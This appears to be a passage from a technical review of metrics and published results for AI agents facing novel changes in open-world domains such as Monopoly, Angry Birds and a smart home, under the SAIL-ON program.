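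The two agents differ in time to recovery, which evaluators could define as the number of novel instances before an agent reaches a set share of the baseline's normal level and stays there. At 90% of normal, which is 0.72 here, the sudden agent recovers after 29 instances and the gradual agent after 90. The order reverses at 75% of normal, or 0.60, where the gradual agent recovers after ten instances and the sudden agent still takes 29. Evaluators should base the threshold on what users need, and publishing the whole curve lets readers apply their own.

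Time to recovery also depends less on trial length than overall NRP does. If the trial had 200 novel instances, the sudden agent's average would rise to 0.66 and its NRP would rise from 0.75 to 0.82, only because the bad start would count for less. Its time to recovery would still be 29.

Time to recovery is hard to measure because single results are noisy. An agent that wins 72% of its games on average will win at least eight out of ten only about 44% of the time, so a rule that requires eight wins in the last ten games would often miss a recovery. Averaging many trials, aligned at the point when the novelty appears, gives a smoother curve. But if the agent recovers suddenly at a different point in each trial, the average will show a gradual recovery that didn't happen in any of them. Evaluators need either longer windows within each trial or a statistical test for when performance rose.

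Leaving out trials in which an agent never recovers would repeat the mistake of FN-CDT, which averages only over the novelties that an agent detected. After a severe novelty, it may be impossible for any agent to return to 90% of normal performance. NovelGym's rule avoids this problem by waiting until performance stops changing, at whatever level. An agent that quickly levels off at poor performance then appears to adapt fast, so time to adapt has to be reported with the level of performance reached.

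### Failing to notice and failing to adapt

The sudden agent may have performed poorly for 29 instances because it detected the change after four and needed 25 more to learn a better way to play, or because it detected the change only after 25 and then needed just four more. The performance curve is the same in both cases, but its developers would have to work on learning in the first and on detection in the second.

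Detection delay helps to tell the slow learner from the late noticer if each agent reports the novelty when it begins to adapt. Evaluators can test the difference directly with "given detection" runs, in which they tell the agent when the novelty begins. If told at once, the slow learner would still need 25 instances to learn, and its average would rise only from 0.598 to 0.615. The late noticer would need four instances, and its average would rise to 0.703. Their NRPs, both 0.75 before, would rise to 0.77 for the slow learner and 0.88 for the late noticer.

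Both agents settle at 0.72 after adapting, below their original 0.80, and telling them about the change can't close that gap. The agents may have adapted incompletely, or the novelty may make the task harder for everyone, but the paired runs can't distinguish these explanations. Testing a strong reference agent after ample practice under the novelty would give a rough idea of the achievable level.

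Evaluators can also find detection without adaptation in ordinary runs by comparing detection scores with performance scores. On novelty 15 in the Angry Birds experiment, Agent A correctly detected the change in 84% of trials, after about nine levels on average, but scored nothing afterwards. Telling it about the change sooner would have made little difference. The robust agent shows that an agent can also perform well without detecting the novelty, so a given-detection run may leave an agent's score unchanged because it was already coping.

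The paired comparison works only if the signal is the only difference between the runs. When Holder and colleagues ran the smart-home test, the agent received correct labels only after it declared novelty, and then for half of its classifications. Announcing the change in that test would probably also make the labels arrive earlier, so the gain would come from both earlier warning and more information. The announcement also removes false alarms, so an agent that performs worse when it adapts to a change that hasn't happened will gain for that reason as well.

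The same agent also has to be tested both with and without being told about the novelty, which doesn't always happen. In NovPhy, Gamage and colleagues told the seven learning agents when the novelty arrived but did not tell the three rule-based ones. This was reasonable for agents without a detector, but it means that comparing the two groups mixes the effects of method and information. The results also can't show how much the learning agents would have lost by having to notice the change themselves.

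## Describing a novelty and estimating its difficulty

An agent can notice that its world has changed and perform well afterwards without being able to say what changed. SAIL-ON therefore also tested characterisation, the ability to describe a novelty. Agents and evaluators needed a shared vocabulary for this, so a working group of SAIL-ON researchers sorted novelties into eight types, called the novelty hierarchy.

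### The eight types

Holder and colleagues give the final version, with an example of each type from chess.

| Type | What is new | Chess example |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Things without goals | The board has more columns |
| Agents | Beings with goals | The opponent uses a new opening strategy |
| Actions | The behaviour of other agents | The opponent takes more time per move |
| Relations | Fixed properties that link several entities | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
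| Interactions | Behaviour that affects several entities | Capturing an opponent's piece also removes the agent's piece |
| Environment | Elements that don't depend on a specific entity | All pieces move forward one square every three turns |
| Goals | The objectives of other agents | To win, a player must capture one of each type of piece |
| Events | Series of changes that agents don't directly cause | Captured pieces return to the game after a delay |

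Within each type, the new element may be a class, an attribute or a representation. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) includes an attribute novelty from Monopoly in which the blue property Boardwalk turns lime green, a colour no other property has. A player must own every property of a colour before building on any of them, so Boardwalk's owner could then build at once. A representation novelty changes how the domain specifies its entities, for example by using a different coordinate system.

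SAIL-ON introduced the types in stages. According to Doctor, Task and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains*, the first phase covered objects, the second added the next four types, and the third added the rest. Their list has "rules" as the sixth type, defined as global constraints that affect all entities. The final version has "environment" instead, which also covers conditions that vary from place to place, such as wind in one part of the map. A version from about January 2022 already has "environments", but papers from 2023 still list "rules", so results for characterising the sixth type may not mean the same thing in different papers.

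Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023) explain in *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* that the types in the novelty hierarchy need not form a hierarchy, and that the word is kept for historical reasons. A higher type number doesn't mean a harder novelty either. An opponent who thinks for longer (type 3) may not make the game any harder for a chess program, while a wider board (type 1) could make the program useless.

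The working group intended the types to be mutually exclusive, but the boundaries are loose. In *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain*, missile sites that become mobile are an action novelty, but if they also move towards the jet, they are an interaction novelty. A broken sensor that sends no data is a relation novelty, but one that sends false data is an interaction novelty. The military team acknowledges that some novelties fit several types and picks the best fit for each.

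Molineaux and colleagues report that the teams building novelties followed different standards because the definitions were ambiguous, so they wrote a formal test for each type of novelty. They describe a domain in a formal language, listing its objects, their properties, the available actions and the effects of each action. A novelty is a sequence of edits to that description, and its type depends on which parts the edits change. For example, an edit that changes how hard other agents push in CartPole is an agent novelty, and an edit that lets an agent take control of a different cart is an interaction novelty.

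The formal tests don't always match the organisers' classification of the chess examples. The organisers call the swap of rooks and bishops a relation novelty, but it fails the formal test for relation novelties and passes the one for object novelties. The relation test requires a property that links at least two entities and stays fixed during play, whereas a piece's position belongs to one piece and changes whenever the piece moves.

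Definitions also differ on whether a change to the tested agent's goal counts as a novelty. The organisers define a goal novelty as a new objective for other agents, but the new winning condition in their chess example seems to apply to the tested agent too. The military team rules out changing the tested agent's goal because it thinks this would defeat the purpose of the experiment. Molineaux and colleagues count any change in how the domain calculates performance as a novelty.

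Molineaux and colleagues also depart from the program's definition of novelty as a violated assumption. They define it as a difference between two environments, regardless of what the agent has experienced, because otherwise two agents with different histories would never face the "same" novelty. This makes agents easier to compare, but a change can then count as novel even if the agent already knows how to deal with it.

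### Scoring a description

In the last phase of SAIL-ON, agents had to describe novelties according to the hierarchy, in a language that the agent and domain teams had agreed on. The eight program-wide measures that the organisers list cover only detection and task performance, not these descriptions.

The simplest score would be the share of trials in which the agent names the right type. If all eight types were equally common, random guessing would score 12.5%. Because the boundaries between types are ambiguous, even a well-informed agent would score below 100%. For example, it would lose marks for calling a mobile missile site an interaction novelty if the evaluators had filed it under actions. Evaluators could estimate how much this matters by asking several domain experts to label the same novelties and measuring how often they agree.

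In image recognition, an agent can characterise a novelty by grouping unfamiliar images into new classes. Sail-On Client supports a protocol for this, described in DARPA SAIL-ON's *Continuous Open-set Novelty Detection, Discovery, Adaptation (CONDDA)*. The agent starts with $K$ known classes and one "unknown" class. When it can consistently recognise that certain unknown images belong together, it adds a "discovered" class for them, so after $D$ discoveries it chooses among $K + D + 1$ classes. For example, a wildlife classifier that knows ten species would start with 11 classes and have 13 after discovering two new species. The protocol can run with or without telling the agent when the novelty begins. According to the documentation, DARPA did not use the protocol in its evaluation.

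The agent can't know the name of a new species, so evaluators have to match the groups it forms to the true classes before scoring them. A common method matches each true class with at most one group, choosing the matches that give the most correct images. Suppose the new images show 20 foxes and 10 badgers. The agent puts all the badgers in one group but splits the foxes into a group of 14 and a group of 6, perhaps because some have winter coats. The best matching counts 14 foxes and 10 badgers as correct, or 80%. The agent loses 20% even though it never put two species in the same group, so the score depends partly on how finely the evaluators divide the classes.

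The military scenario instead infers characterisation from the mission's result. A justified abort earns half marks. The accompanying table of metrics marks the novelty as accurately characterised after either a win or an abort, so only the half mark distinguishes partial from full understanding.

However, a mission result is weak evidence of understanding. A jet that happens to take a wide route may destroy the target and score 1 without learning that the missiles' range has increased, while a jet that works out the new range exactly, but only because a missile has hit it, scores 0. This scoring is reasonable if the aim is to measure military value. To measure characterisation, the evaluators could ask the agent to estimate the missiles' range and compare its answer with the true range.

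### Why characterisation did little for adaptation

Holder and colleagues report that the agent teams developed methods for characterising novelties, but that this ability "did not significantly enhance" how well agents adapted. This is surprising, because a player who knows what has changed should be better able to respond.

One possible reason is that the agents had no use for the descriptions. *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (2021) pairs characterisation with response, so the agent chooses how to act based on its description of the novelty. *Lifelong and Continual Learning Dialogue Systems* (2022) adds that a characterisation is of little use without a strategy for adapting to the novelty. An agent that retrains in the same way after every novelty gains nothing from learning that a particular novelty was an interaction.

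The vocabulary may also have been too coarse to guide a response. It had to work in every domain, so it describes novelties in general terms, but an agent usually needs specific values. For example, the Monopoly agent in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* keeps expected values for rents, prices and dice, updates them when it detects a change, and uses them to evaluate its position. For the dice, it combines its earlier belief with the rolls it has seen. If its initial belief that the die is fair counts as much as 60 rolls, and it then sees 20 sixes in 40 rolls, its estimate for a six rises from 17% to (10 + 20)/(60 + 40) = 30%. It can then recalculate how often players will land on each property, which it couldn't do from the label "object novelty, attribute".

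In a practical sense, the Monopoly agent characterises the novelty very well without naming its type. The organisers' finding is therefore better evidence that agents don't need to label a novelty than that they don't need to understand it. The fighter jet also needs to know the missiles' new range before it can redraw its map of risky airspace.

Evaluators could test the explanations by extending the given-detection condition. In one group of runs, they would tell the agent only the novelty's start time. In a second they would add its type, and in a third the exact change. If the exact change improved performance but the type didn't, the vocabulary was too coarse. If neither helped, the agent either had no way to use the information or already handled the novelty without it.

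### Invisible and harmless novelties

Scores for detection, recovery and characterisation all depend on the novelty as well as the agent. An agent that misses half the novelties in one test may be better than one that misses a tenth in another, if the first test's novelties were much harder to notice.

Some are impossible to notice. Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, separate the state of the world from what the agent observes and from how the agent interprets its observations. Let $E$ be the set of world states experienced so far and $D_w$ a measure of how much two states differ for the task. A new state $w'$ is a world novelty if

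$$\min_{w \in E} D_w(w, w') > \delta_w$$

A world state $w'$ is novel if even the most similar earlier state differs from it by more than a threshold $\delta_w$. An observation novelty is defined the same way, but the difference is measured on what the agent receives through its sensors. An agent novelty is an observation that the agent itself treats as novel.

These can occur in different combinations, and several have names:

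| Name | What happens | Likely result in a trial |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | The world and the observations are novel, and the agent reports it | Correct detection |
| Imperceptible | The world is novel but the observations are not | A miss that no agent could reliably avoid |
| Ignored | The world or the observations are novel, but the agent doesn't report it | A miss |
| Faux | The world is not novel, but the observations are or the agent reports novelty | A false alarm, if the agent reports it |

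A faulty video link could cause a faux novelty by changing the picture while the scene stays the same. CDT penalises the agent for reporting it, even though the agent's input has changed.

Boult and colleagues measure the harm separately, as regret. If $\ell(w, a)$ is the loss from taking action $a$ in world $w$, and $a^*$ is the best action there, then

$$R(w, a) = \ell(w, a) - \ell(w, a^*)$$

A managed novelty causes the agent little or no regret. The term "nuisance novelty" has two meanings. Boult and colleagues use it when regret calculated from the true world differs significantly from regret calculated from observations. The military team cites them but uses the term for a change that probably doesn't matter, such as a missile that travels 51 km when the agent expects at most 50.

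The CartPole experiment by Boult and colleagues shows that whether an agent notices a novelty can be quite separate from whether the novelty hurts its performance. The agent sees only the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. It cannot see quantities such as gravity, the pole's length and the force of each push. Before each move, it simulates a push to the left and a push to the right, then picks the one that should leave the pole closest to upright. Boult and colleagues gave this agent wrong values for the hidden quantities and never let it correct them.

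They measured how much the agent's predictions differed from what happened, averaged over 20 starting positions. The prediction error grew as the true push force moved away from the value the agent assumed. But the agent balanced the pole just as well, except when the pushes were too weak to counter gravity or strong enough to knock the pole over at once. Wrong values for gravity and the pole's length also did little harm. The agent only has to choose left or right, and the better direction is usually the same whatever the strength of the push.

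A steady horizontal force on the cart changes which direction the agent should push. Performance dropped as the gap between the true and assumed forces grew. If the horizontal force exceeded the agent's push, the pole fell whatever the agent did.

A test built around push force would therefore suit an agent that tracks prediction errors, but it would measure almost nothing about recovery, because there is little to recover from. With the longer-range missile site, by contrast, the jet may see nothing unusual until a missile hits it and the mission is lost.

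Boult and colleagues advise evaluators to avoid novelties of these awkward kinds, or at least to account for them in the metrics. To do so, evaluators must choose a measure of difference and a threshold, and those choices affect how a change is classified. *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty* (2025), which generalises the theory, allows a measure that ignores changes irrelevant to the task. Under such a measure, a harmless change of colour is not a novelty, but under one that registers every change, an agent that doesn't report the new colour has missed a novelty.

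### Easy, medium and hard

SAIL-ON's domain teams usually made easy, medium and hard versions of each novelty. The military team proposed drawing the missiles' range from a normal distribution with a mean of 50 km and a standard deviation of 2 km for easy, 55 km and 2.5 km for medium, and 60 km and 3 km for hard. These distributions overlap, so a medium draw would exceed a hard one about 10% of the time. The team used fixed values for its first tests.

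How hard these ranges are depends on how far the jet normally stays from the missile sites. A jet that stays 56 km away would be out of reach in 99.9% of easy draws, 66% of medium draws and 9% of hard draws. A jet that stays 65 km away would be out of reach in about 95% of hard draws.

Pinto, Xue and colleagues, in *The Difficulty of Novelty Detection in Open-World Physical Domains*, tried to calculate difficulty in advance for Angry Birds, without using data from any agent. They considered objects that look the same but have changed physical properties, such as weight, friction or bounciness. A player can detect such a change only by making the object move in a way that reveals it. Their method has four steps:

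1. Find the objects that a bird can hit directly.
2. For each of these targets, predict which other objects will fall, slide or tip over after the hit.
3. Check whether the altered object moves in a revealing way. Changed friction shows when a block slides, for example, but not when it falls.
4. Turn the results into a difficulty between 0 and 1.

The last step estimates difficulty with two algorithms. Probabilistic interaction difficulty (PID) adds up, shot by shot, the share of targets that would reveal nothing. It stops at the first shot where at least one target would reveal the change, then divides the total by the number of birds. Best-shot interaction difficulty (BID) assumes the player always hits the target that disturbs the most relevant objects. It counts the shots before one reveals the change and divides that count by the number of birds.

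Suppose a level has four birds and five targets, and hitting any one of the targets would not reveal the change. After the best shot, four targets remain and one would reveal it, so PID is (1 + 0.75)/4 = 0.44. If the second-best-placed bird, fired at the most informative target, does reveal the change, the player has wasted one shot and BID is 1/4 = 0.25. Pinto and colleagues gave the two equal weight, so the level's difficulty is 0.34. If no shot can reveal the change, both values are 1 and the novelty is imperceptible in practice.

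PID can rank levels sensibly, but despite its name it is not the probability of missing the novelty. If the player has four birds and one of five targets would reveal the change from the start, PID is 0.8/4 = 0.2. A player who chose targets at random would miss the change with probability $0.8^4$, or 41%, if the shots didn't alter the layout.

### The test on human players

To check the measure, Pinto and colleagues recruited 20 volunteers aged 20 to 35. Each played 10 ordinary levels to learn the game's physics, then 15 levels that each contained one of three novelties:

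- Pigs fell more slowly because gravity acted on them less strongly.
- Wooden blocks were four times as bouncy.
- Stone blocks had five times the "life", which made them harder to destroy.

For each novelty, the researchers calculated the difficulty of 100 generated levels, split them into easy, medium and hard thirds, and picked test levels at random from each third. Players had one attempt at each novel level. If a player noticed a change, the researchers recorded how many shots it had taken and asked for a short description to confirm that the player had identified the novelty.

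For all three novelties, the detection rate was highest on easy levels and lowest on hard ones. Every player noticed the slow-falling pigs on easy levels, and none did on hard levels, so a single detection rate for that novelty could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on which levels the evaluators chose.

The number of shots also mostly matched the predictions, except for stone, where players who noticed the change needed fewer shots on medium levels than on easy ones. Pinto and colleagues observed that some players had spotted the tougher stone early but fired more shots to make sure. This is the same trade-off between delay and false alarms, since a cautious player appears slower to detect the change.

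The study is encouraging but small. Each player had 15 levels across three novelties and three difficulties, which is fewer than two per combination on average. If each of the 20 players tried one hard level with slow pigs, zero detections would still be compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 14%. Players also met each novelty several times, although the measure applies to a first encounter, and someone who has just seen wood bounce oddly will watch for it in the next level.

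No AI agents took part because, as Pinto, Xue and colleagues (2021) explain in the paper's first version, no open-world agents for Angry Birds were publicly available. The measure assumes a player who knows the normal physics perfectly and notices any visible departure from it. It therefore gives a lower limit on difficulty, and a real agent may find a level rated easy hard. It also ignores the size of the change, so a block three times as heavy as normal gets the same difficulty as one twice as heavy, although small changes usually take longer to detect. Researchers would also have to rewrite the reasoning about how objects move for every new domain.

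Within Angry Birds, the measure could still make comparisons of detection delay fairer. Suppose an agent plays six novel levels before declaring novelty, but in four of them no shot could have revealed the change. Its FN-CDT is 6, although only two levels gave it a chance to detect the novelty. Counting only those two levels would distinguish a slow agent from one that faced a run of uninformative levels.

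### Domain complexity

Some SAIL-ON researchers hoped to predict difficulty from the domain itself. Doctor, Task and colleagues distinguish complexity, the space of possibilities in a domain, from difficulty, the challenge a specific novelty poses within that space. They divide complexity into an intrinsic part, which is the same for every agent, and an extrinsic part, which depends on the agent's skills and goals. A rock on the road adds to the intrinsic complexity for every agent, but it is an obstacle only for some, such as a robot vacuum cleaner but not a bulldozer.

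Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains*, propose three groups of complexity measures, covering dimensionality, sparsity and diversity. Their examples show why such measures can't be converted directly into difficulty. A busy street is far more complex than a chessboard, but driving forward one metre is easier than beating a strong chess player. Increasing the number of paths in a maze from two to ten makes it harder if only one leads out, but not if they all do. Adding a boulder makes the maze more complex but can make the task easier by blocking a wrong path.

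Complexity affects how often an agent raises false alarms. Doctor and colleagues describe an underwater robot developed in a simulator, where its sensor readings changed only when something had really changed. In the sea, noise altered the readings constantly. A robot in this position keeps reporting differences from its model of the world and replanning, and it may freeze or drift off course. The developers fixed the problem by simplifying the sensor data before the planner used them. Testing only in the simulator would have missed this weakness because the simulator had no noise.

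Even the program's difficulty labels varied in meaning. In the first of these two papers, easy, medium and hard describe how difficult a novelty is both to detect and to accommodate, while in the second they describe only how difficult it is to accommodate. The CartPole results show that detection and accommodation can differ completely in difficulty for the same change.

Looking back on the program, Holder and colleagues conclude that there is no clear way to measure a task's difficulty in advance. They know of no set of variables that determines difficulty, and it depends heavily on the agent's abilities. They still think it is worth looking for features of domains and novelties that make adaptation harder.

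Evaluators can measure a novelty's impact after creating it. *Human in the Loop Novelty Generation* (2023) judged whether a Monopoly novelty was worth using by how much it raised or lowered a baseline agent's win rate. It first estimated the normal win rate from 20 sets of 10,000 games, with each set accurate to within about half a percentage point. This method measures how much a novelty affects one agent that doesn't adapt, but not how hard the novelty is to notice or how much of any loss an adapting agent could recover.

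## What agents scored

In their retrospective, Holder and colleagues drew lessons from SAIL-ON's three major evaluations but did not fully review the results, so most published scores come from papers by individual teams. These papers cover different domains, and few include every measure. Each table below compares only agents that faced the same trials. Figures are not comparable across tables because the trials and units differ.

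### Monopoly

The oldest of these results date from 2021, when *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* described a Monopoly agent built by researchers at Arizona State University and Tufts University. The agent looks only one move ahead, because a single dice roll or trade can change the value of a position and the evaluators limited each game to three hours. For each move, it adds up the value of the property it would own, the rent it expects to gain or lose in the short and long term, and the potential of the best colour set it could complete. It rules out moves that risk bankruptcy. The calculation uses current rents, prices and dice odds, so a new rent changes the agent's decisions without retraining.

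The agent played trials of 100 games against three copies of a simple baseline player. A separate evaluation team designed the novelties and put one into each trial. The agent's developers still did not know the details when they published. The evaluators sorted the novelties into new classes (such as new kinds of property), changed attributes (such as rents) and changed representations (such as the order of properties on the board). The detection figures below are shares of correctly detected trials (CDT). The competitor columns give the best result by any other team, so the team may differ between rows.

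| Novelty | Detected, agent | Detected, best competitor | Games won, agent | Games won, best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 76% | 64% |
| Class, easy | 40% | 20% | 71% | 58% |
| Class, medium | 47% | 20% | 65% | 62% |
| Class, hard | 48% | 24% | 29% | 43% |
| Attribute, easy | 90% | 80% | 70% | 62% |
| Attribute, medium | 90% | 90% | 94% | 69% |
| Attribute, hard | 75% | 20% | 62% | 46% |
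| Representation, easy | 52% | 3% | 75% | 58% |
| Representation, medium | 32% | 13% | 78% | 51% |
| Representation, hard | 32% | 20% | 82% | 68% |

The agent had the best win rate in eight of the nine settings. The exception was the hard class novelties, where it won 29% of games, slightly more than the 25% expected if all four players were equal.

The researchers report no delays or false-alarm shares, so when the agent failed to detect 68% of the hard representation novelties, it may have missed them or declared novelty too early. They also don't give the number of trials per row, but the unrounded percentages fit about 25 to 31 (90.32% is 28 out of 31, for example). With 25 trials, the gap between 32% and 20% is three trials, which could easily be chance.

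Detection and winning were only weakly correlated (0.17) across the nine settings. The agent noticed about a third of the medium and hard representation novelties but won slightly more often than in normal games. It noticed nearly half of the hard class novelties and did very badly on them. One likely reason for the weak correlation is that the agent reads some values, perhaps including the new board order, directly from the game state, so it could account for the change whether or not it declared a novelty.

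### HYDRA and other planning agents

Three of SAIL-ON's agent teams published papers in the 2025 special issue of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. All three teams' agents use explicit planning, and at least two repair their model of the domain when it stops matching what happens.

*A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2023) describes HYDRA, a framework for building agents that detect novelty and adapt to it. HYDRA writes its model in PDDL+, a planning language that covers both discrete changes, such as a block breaking, and continuous ones, such as a bird's flight. It treats a large gap between its predictions and what happened as a sign of novelty. It then searches for a change to the model, such as a different value for gravity, that would make its predictions match what happened, and plans again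 with the repaired model. Its developers tested it on Angry Birds, Minecraft and a three-dimensional CartPole. Wiktor Piotrowski and another group adapted HYDRA to a military simulation in *Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World* (2023).

*Coltrane* (Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent meant to immediately detect changes that affect its task and to characterise them from few observations. The agent models the world with a probabilistic program. It looks for the smallest change to that program that explains the new observations, then plans by simulating many possible futures. Its developers tested it on Monopoly and ViZDoom. The third team, led by Goel, combined planning with reinforcement learning and computer vision for Minecraft.

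HYDRA's detection can be compared directly with other agents' in a competition that ran in 2021, before the special issue. Xue, Pinto and colleagues, in *Science Birds Novelty*, report on the Novelty Track of the annual Angry Birds AI competition, which six teams entered. The organisers, from the Australian National University, designed six novelties and kept them secret:

- an egg-shaped object that costs the player 10,000 points when hit
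- a bird that slides along the ground
- red pigs
- a stronger launch for the red bird
- an upside-down game
- swapped colour channels

Each agent played ten trials per novelty, each with 0 to 10 normal levels followed by 40 novel ones. The scores in the table are totals over the novel levels, and a level counts only if the agent destroys every pig. The delay includes the level on which the agent declares novelty, so the best possible delay is 1.

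| Agent | Correctly detected trials | Delay, in levels | Score, in millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIMARRON | 67% | 3.2 | 49.7 |
| Dongqing 1 | 67% | 3.1 | 41.2 |
| HYDRA | 83% | 9.9 | 37.8 |
| BamBirds | 6% | 1.0 | 36.2 |
| OpenMIND | 68% | 1.5 | 28.4 |
| Shiro | 5% | 1.0 | 19.5 |

HYDRA detected the most novelties but took much longer to detect them than its closest rivals. OpenMIND, the agent by Musliner and colleagues, won the detection prize, which combined CDT and delay, but came fifth on score. BamBirds detected almost nothing and still scored 27% more than OpenMIND.

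OpenMIND's detection score was 39 on the two representation novelties, the upside-down game and the swapped colours. That is the maximum, which an agent can reach only by declaring novelty on the first novel level of every trial. But OpenMIND responded poorly to the changes, scoring 3.9 million points on these levels against 9.2 million for CIMARRON, whose detection score was 18.9.

These scores mix ordinary skill with adaptation. BamBirds had the highest total on the two class novelties, the egg and the sliding bird, but fell well behind on the others. It had won the competition's standard track in 2019, so it may just have been good at Angry Birds. Measuring how much each agent lost would require its score on the same kind of level before the change.

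The competition included ten trials without novelty, a control that most other studies lack. But Xue and colleagues calculated detection scores only for the trials with novelty, so the published results don't show how often the agents raised false alarms in the controls. Scoring the controls would have exposed an agent that declared novelty at a fixed point in every trial. If the switching points were spread evenly, an agent that always declared novelty on level 11 would have had a CDT of 100%, a delay of 6 and a detection score of 34, above OpenMIND's winning 26.3.

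### Agents and humans in NovPhy

Gamage and colleagues ran a larger comparison in 2023 with NovPhy, their Angry Birds testbed. They applied eight novelties, one of each type in the novelty hierarchy, to five kinds of physical task, such as rolling a ball into a pig or making an object fall on one. Every agent played 40 trials for each of the 40 combinations, and each trial had 1 to 40 normal tasks followed by 40 novel ones.

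Three of the agents share one neural network, a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns by trial and error how good each shot is likely to be. The offline version does not learn after the change, while the online version keeps training the network. The third version adds NAPPING, a method that Xue (2024) presents in *Advancing AI Capabilities for Dynamic Physical Environments*. NAPPING finds the kinds of situation where the old strategy now fails and changes the agent's actions only in those situations. The table shows the share of the last 20 novel tasks that each version passed, averaged over the five kinds of task.

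| Novelty | Offline | Online | With NAPPING |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs or blocks in a new colour | 65% | 66% | 79% |
| A fan that blows objects sideways | 6% | 21% | 73% |
| A stronger updraught | 7% | 13% | 56% |
| Magnetic wooden balls | 10% | 24% | 75% |
| Slingshot on the other side | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Upside-down gravity | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| An updraught that turns downwards | 7% | 9% | 45% |
| A storm after the first bird | 27% | 21% | 21% |

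Ordinary further training barely helped within 40 tasks, while NAPPING raised the pass rate several-fold on four of the novelties. NAPPING did not help with the moved slingshot or the inverted gravity, because the agent still aimed with a supplied trajectory planner, which it could not change and which assumes a normal slingshot and normal gravity.

Xue developed NAPPING and is also one of NovPhy's joint first authors, so the same group designed the agent and the novelties it was tested on, whereas SAIL-ON kept the two separate. The other two versions faced the same novelties, so the comparison is fair, but the size of NAPPING's gain may not carry over to novelties designed by people outside the group.

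Gamage and colleagues also asked 47 volunteers, none of them experienced players, to play ten trials each. Averaged over the eight novelties, the volunteers passed 84% of their last two novel tasks. Their pass rates ranged from 69% for the magnetic balls to 97% for the moved slingshot, and they passed 92% under inverted gravity, where every agent failed.

The human and agent figures are not directly comparable, so the table leaves the volunteers out. Each trial gave a volunteer only four novel tasks and an agent 40, and the final pass rate covers the last two tasks for people but the last 20 for agents, which favours the agents. Agents beat the volunteers on only one novelty, the magnetic balls, where the NAPPING agent reached 75% against the volunteers' 69%, but it was still behind them after four tasks. The volunteers had the advantage of remembering what they had learned in earlier trials,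 while the evaluators reset the agents between trials. The volunteers also had a lifetime of experience with moving objects.

The detection results have different problems. They cover only the four agents that had to find the novelty unaided, three rule-based and one that shoots at random, and the table averages their results over the eight novelties.

| Agent | Correctly detected trials | Delay, in tasks | Last 20 novel tasks passed |
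|---|---|---|---|
| Datalab | 45% | 7.7 | 10% |
| Eagle's Wing | 45% | 9.5 | 13% |
| Pig Shooter | 15% | 4.8 | 1% |
| Random | 28% | 15.2 | 2% |

Pig Shooter scored below the random agent, whose 28% is a useful baseline. All four agents used an add-on detector that monitors how often the agent passes its tasks. For the rule-based agents, it raises an alarm when the pass rate over ten tasks moves 1.5 standard deviations from normal. Pig Shooter fires straight at the pigs and usually gets the same result throughout a trial, so its pass rate hardly changes when the world changes. Gamage and colleagues tried several detector settings and, for each agent, kept the one that gave the highest CDT, so these figures are somewhat optimistic.

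The volunteers correctly detected 96% of novelties, with an average delay of 1.07 tasks. They could see the whole screen, whereas the agents' detectors received only passes and failures. The gap between the volunteers and the agents therefore reflects the poor detectors as well as the agents' abilities.

### OTACON in the smart home

The most complete set of scores is for OTACON, the smart-home agent in Holder and colleagues' 2025 study. OTACON learns a probability model of normal sensor data and calculates the surprisal of each new observation, which is the negative logarithm of its probability under the model. Using natural logarithms, an observation with a probability of 50% has a surprisal of 0.69 and one with a probability of 1% has a surprisal of 4.6. OTACON also calculates surprisal for its activity classifier's labels and accuracy, so it checks for prediction errors as well as unexpected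 inputs.

One strange day would be an anomaly, so OTACON passes the stream of surprisals to a change-point detector, which estimates the probability that the whole pattern has shifted. The detector also keeps a probability for each possible run length, the number of days since the last change. If the probability of a shift exceeds a threshold, OTACON uses the most probable run length to date the shift. For example, if it detects a shift on day 60 and the most probable run length is 14 days, it dates the shift to day 46. It then replaces its old training data with data from that day on and retrains the classifier at intervals as new examples arrive.

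The evaluation team at Washington State University designed eight novelties and revealed them to OTACON's developers only after the test. Each row below covers 90 trials. The last two columns are percentages of the baseline's accuracy before the change. OTACON's figure is its overall NRP, and the baseline's is estimated from OTACON's published NRP and PTI.

| Novelty | Correctly detected | False alarms | Delay, in days | OTACON after, % of normal | Baseline after, % of normal |
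|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra sensors | 17% | 0% | 103.0 | 104 | 101 |
| Resident's routine shifts | 94% | 3% | 13.5 | 94 | 82 |
| Another resident's behaviour | 90% | 2% | 6.5 | 118 | 82 |
| Sensors off in one room | 17% | 1% | 95.2 | 105 | 102 |
| Visitors | 91% | 9% | 0.9 | 92 | 60 |
| Cold weather triggers sensors | 57% | 11% | 36.5 | 116 | 105 |
| Fake departures from home | 87% | 0% | 18.7 | 111 | 95 |
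| Day speeds up | 22% | 0% | 48.2 | 106 | 100 |

Four of the novelties lowered the baseline's accuracy, and OTACON detected these in 87% to 94% of trials. For the four that did not, it detected the change in 17% to 57% of trials. Its long detection delays on the extra and missing sensors are weak evidence about its speed because they come from only 15 of 90 trials each.

The difficulty levels did not work as the evaluators expected in the test where the resident pretends to go for walks to please a carer. The hard version, with 18 fake departures a day, caused the largest initial drop in accuracy, but OTACON recovered from it in the fewest days. The extra departures probably gave it more examples to learn from.

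Holder and colleagues compared OTACON with two standard methods for detecting drift in data. The Drift Detection Method monitors the classifier's error rate. Accuracy varies so much from day to day in this test that the method raised false alarms in 76% to 100% of trials, even after tuning. The second method, an incremental Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, checks whether the distribution of each input feature has changed. After tuning, it raised an alarm once 60% of the features had changed.

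Holder and colleagues conclude that OTACON outperforms both. But on the cold-weather novelty the feature test did better on all three measures, with 90% correct detections against 57%, 9% false alarms against 11%, and a delay of 30 days against 36.5. (Its figures for visitors, 0.865 and 0.144, add up to more than 1. The 0.865 is probably a slip for 0.856, or 77 of 90 trials.)

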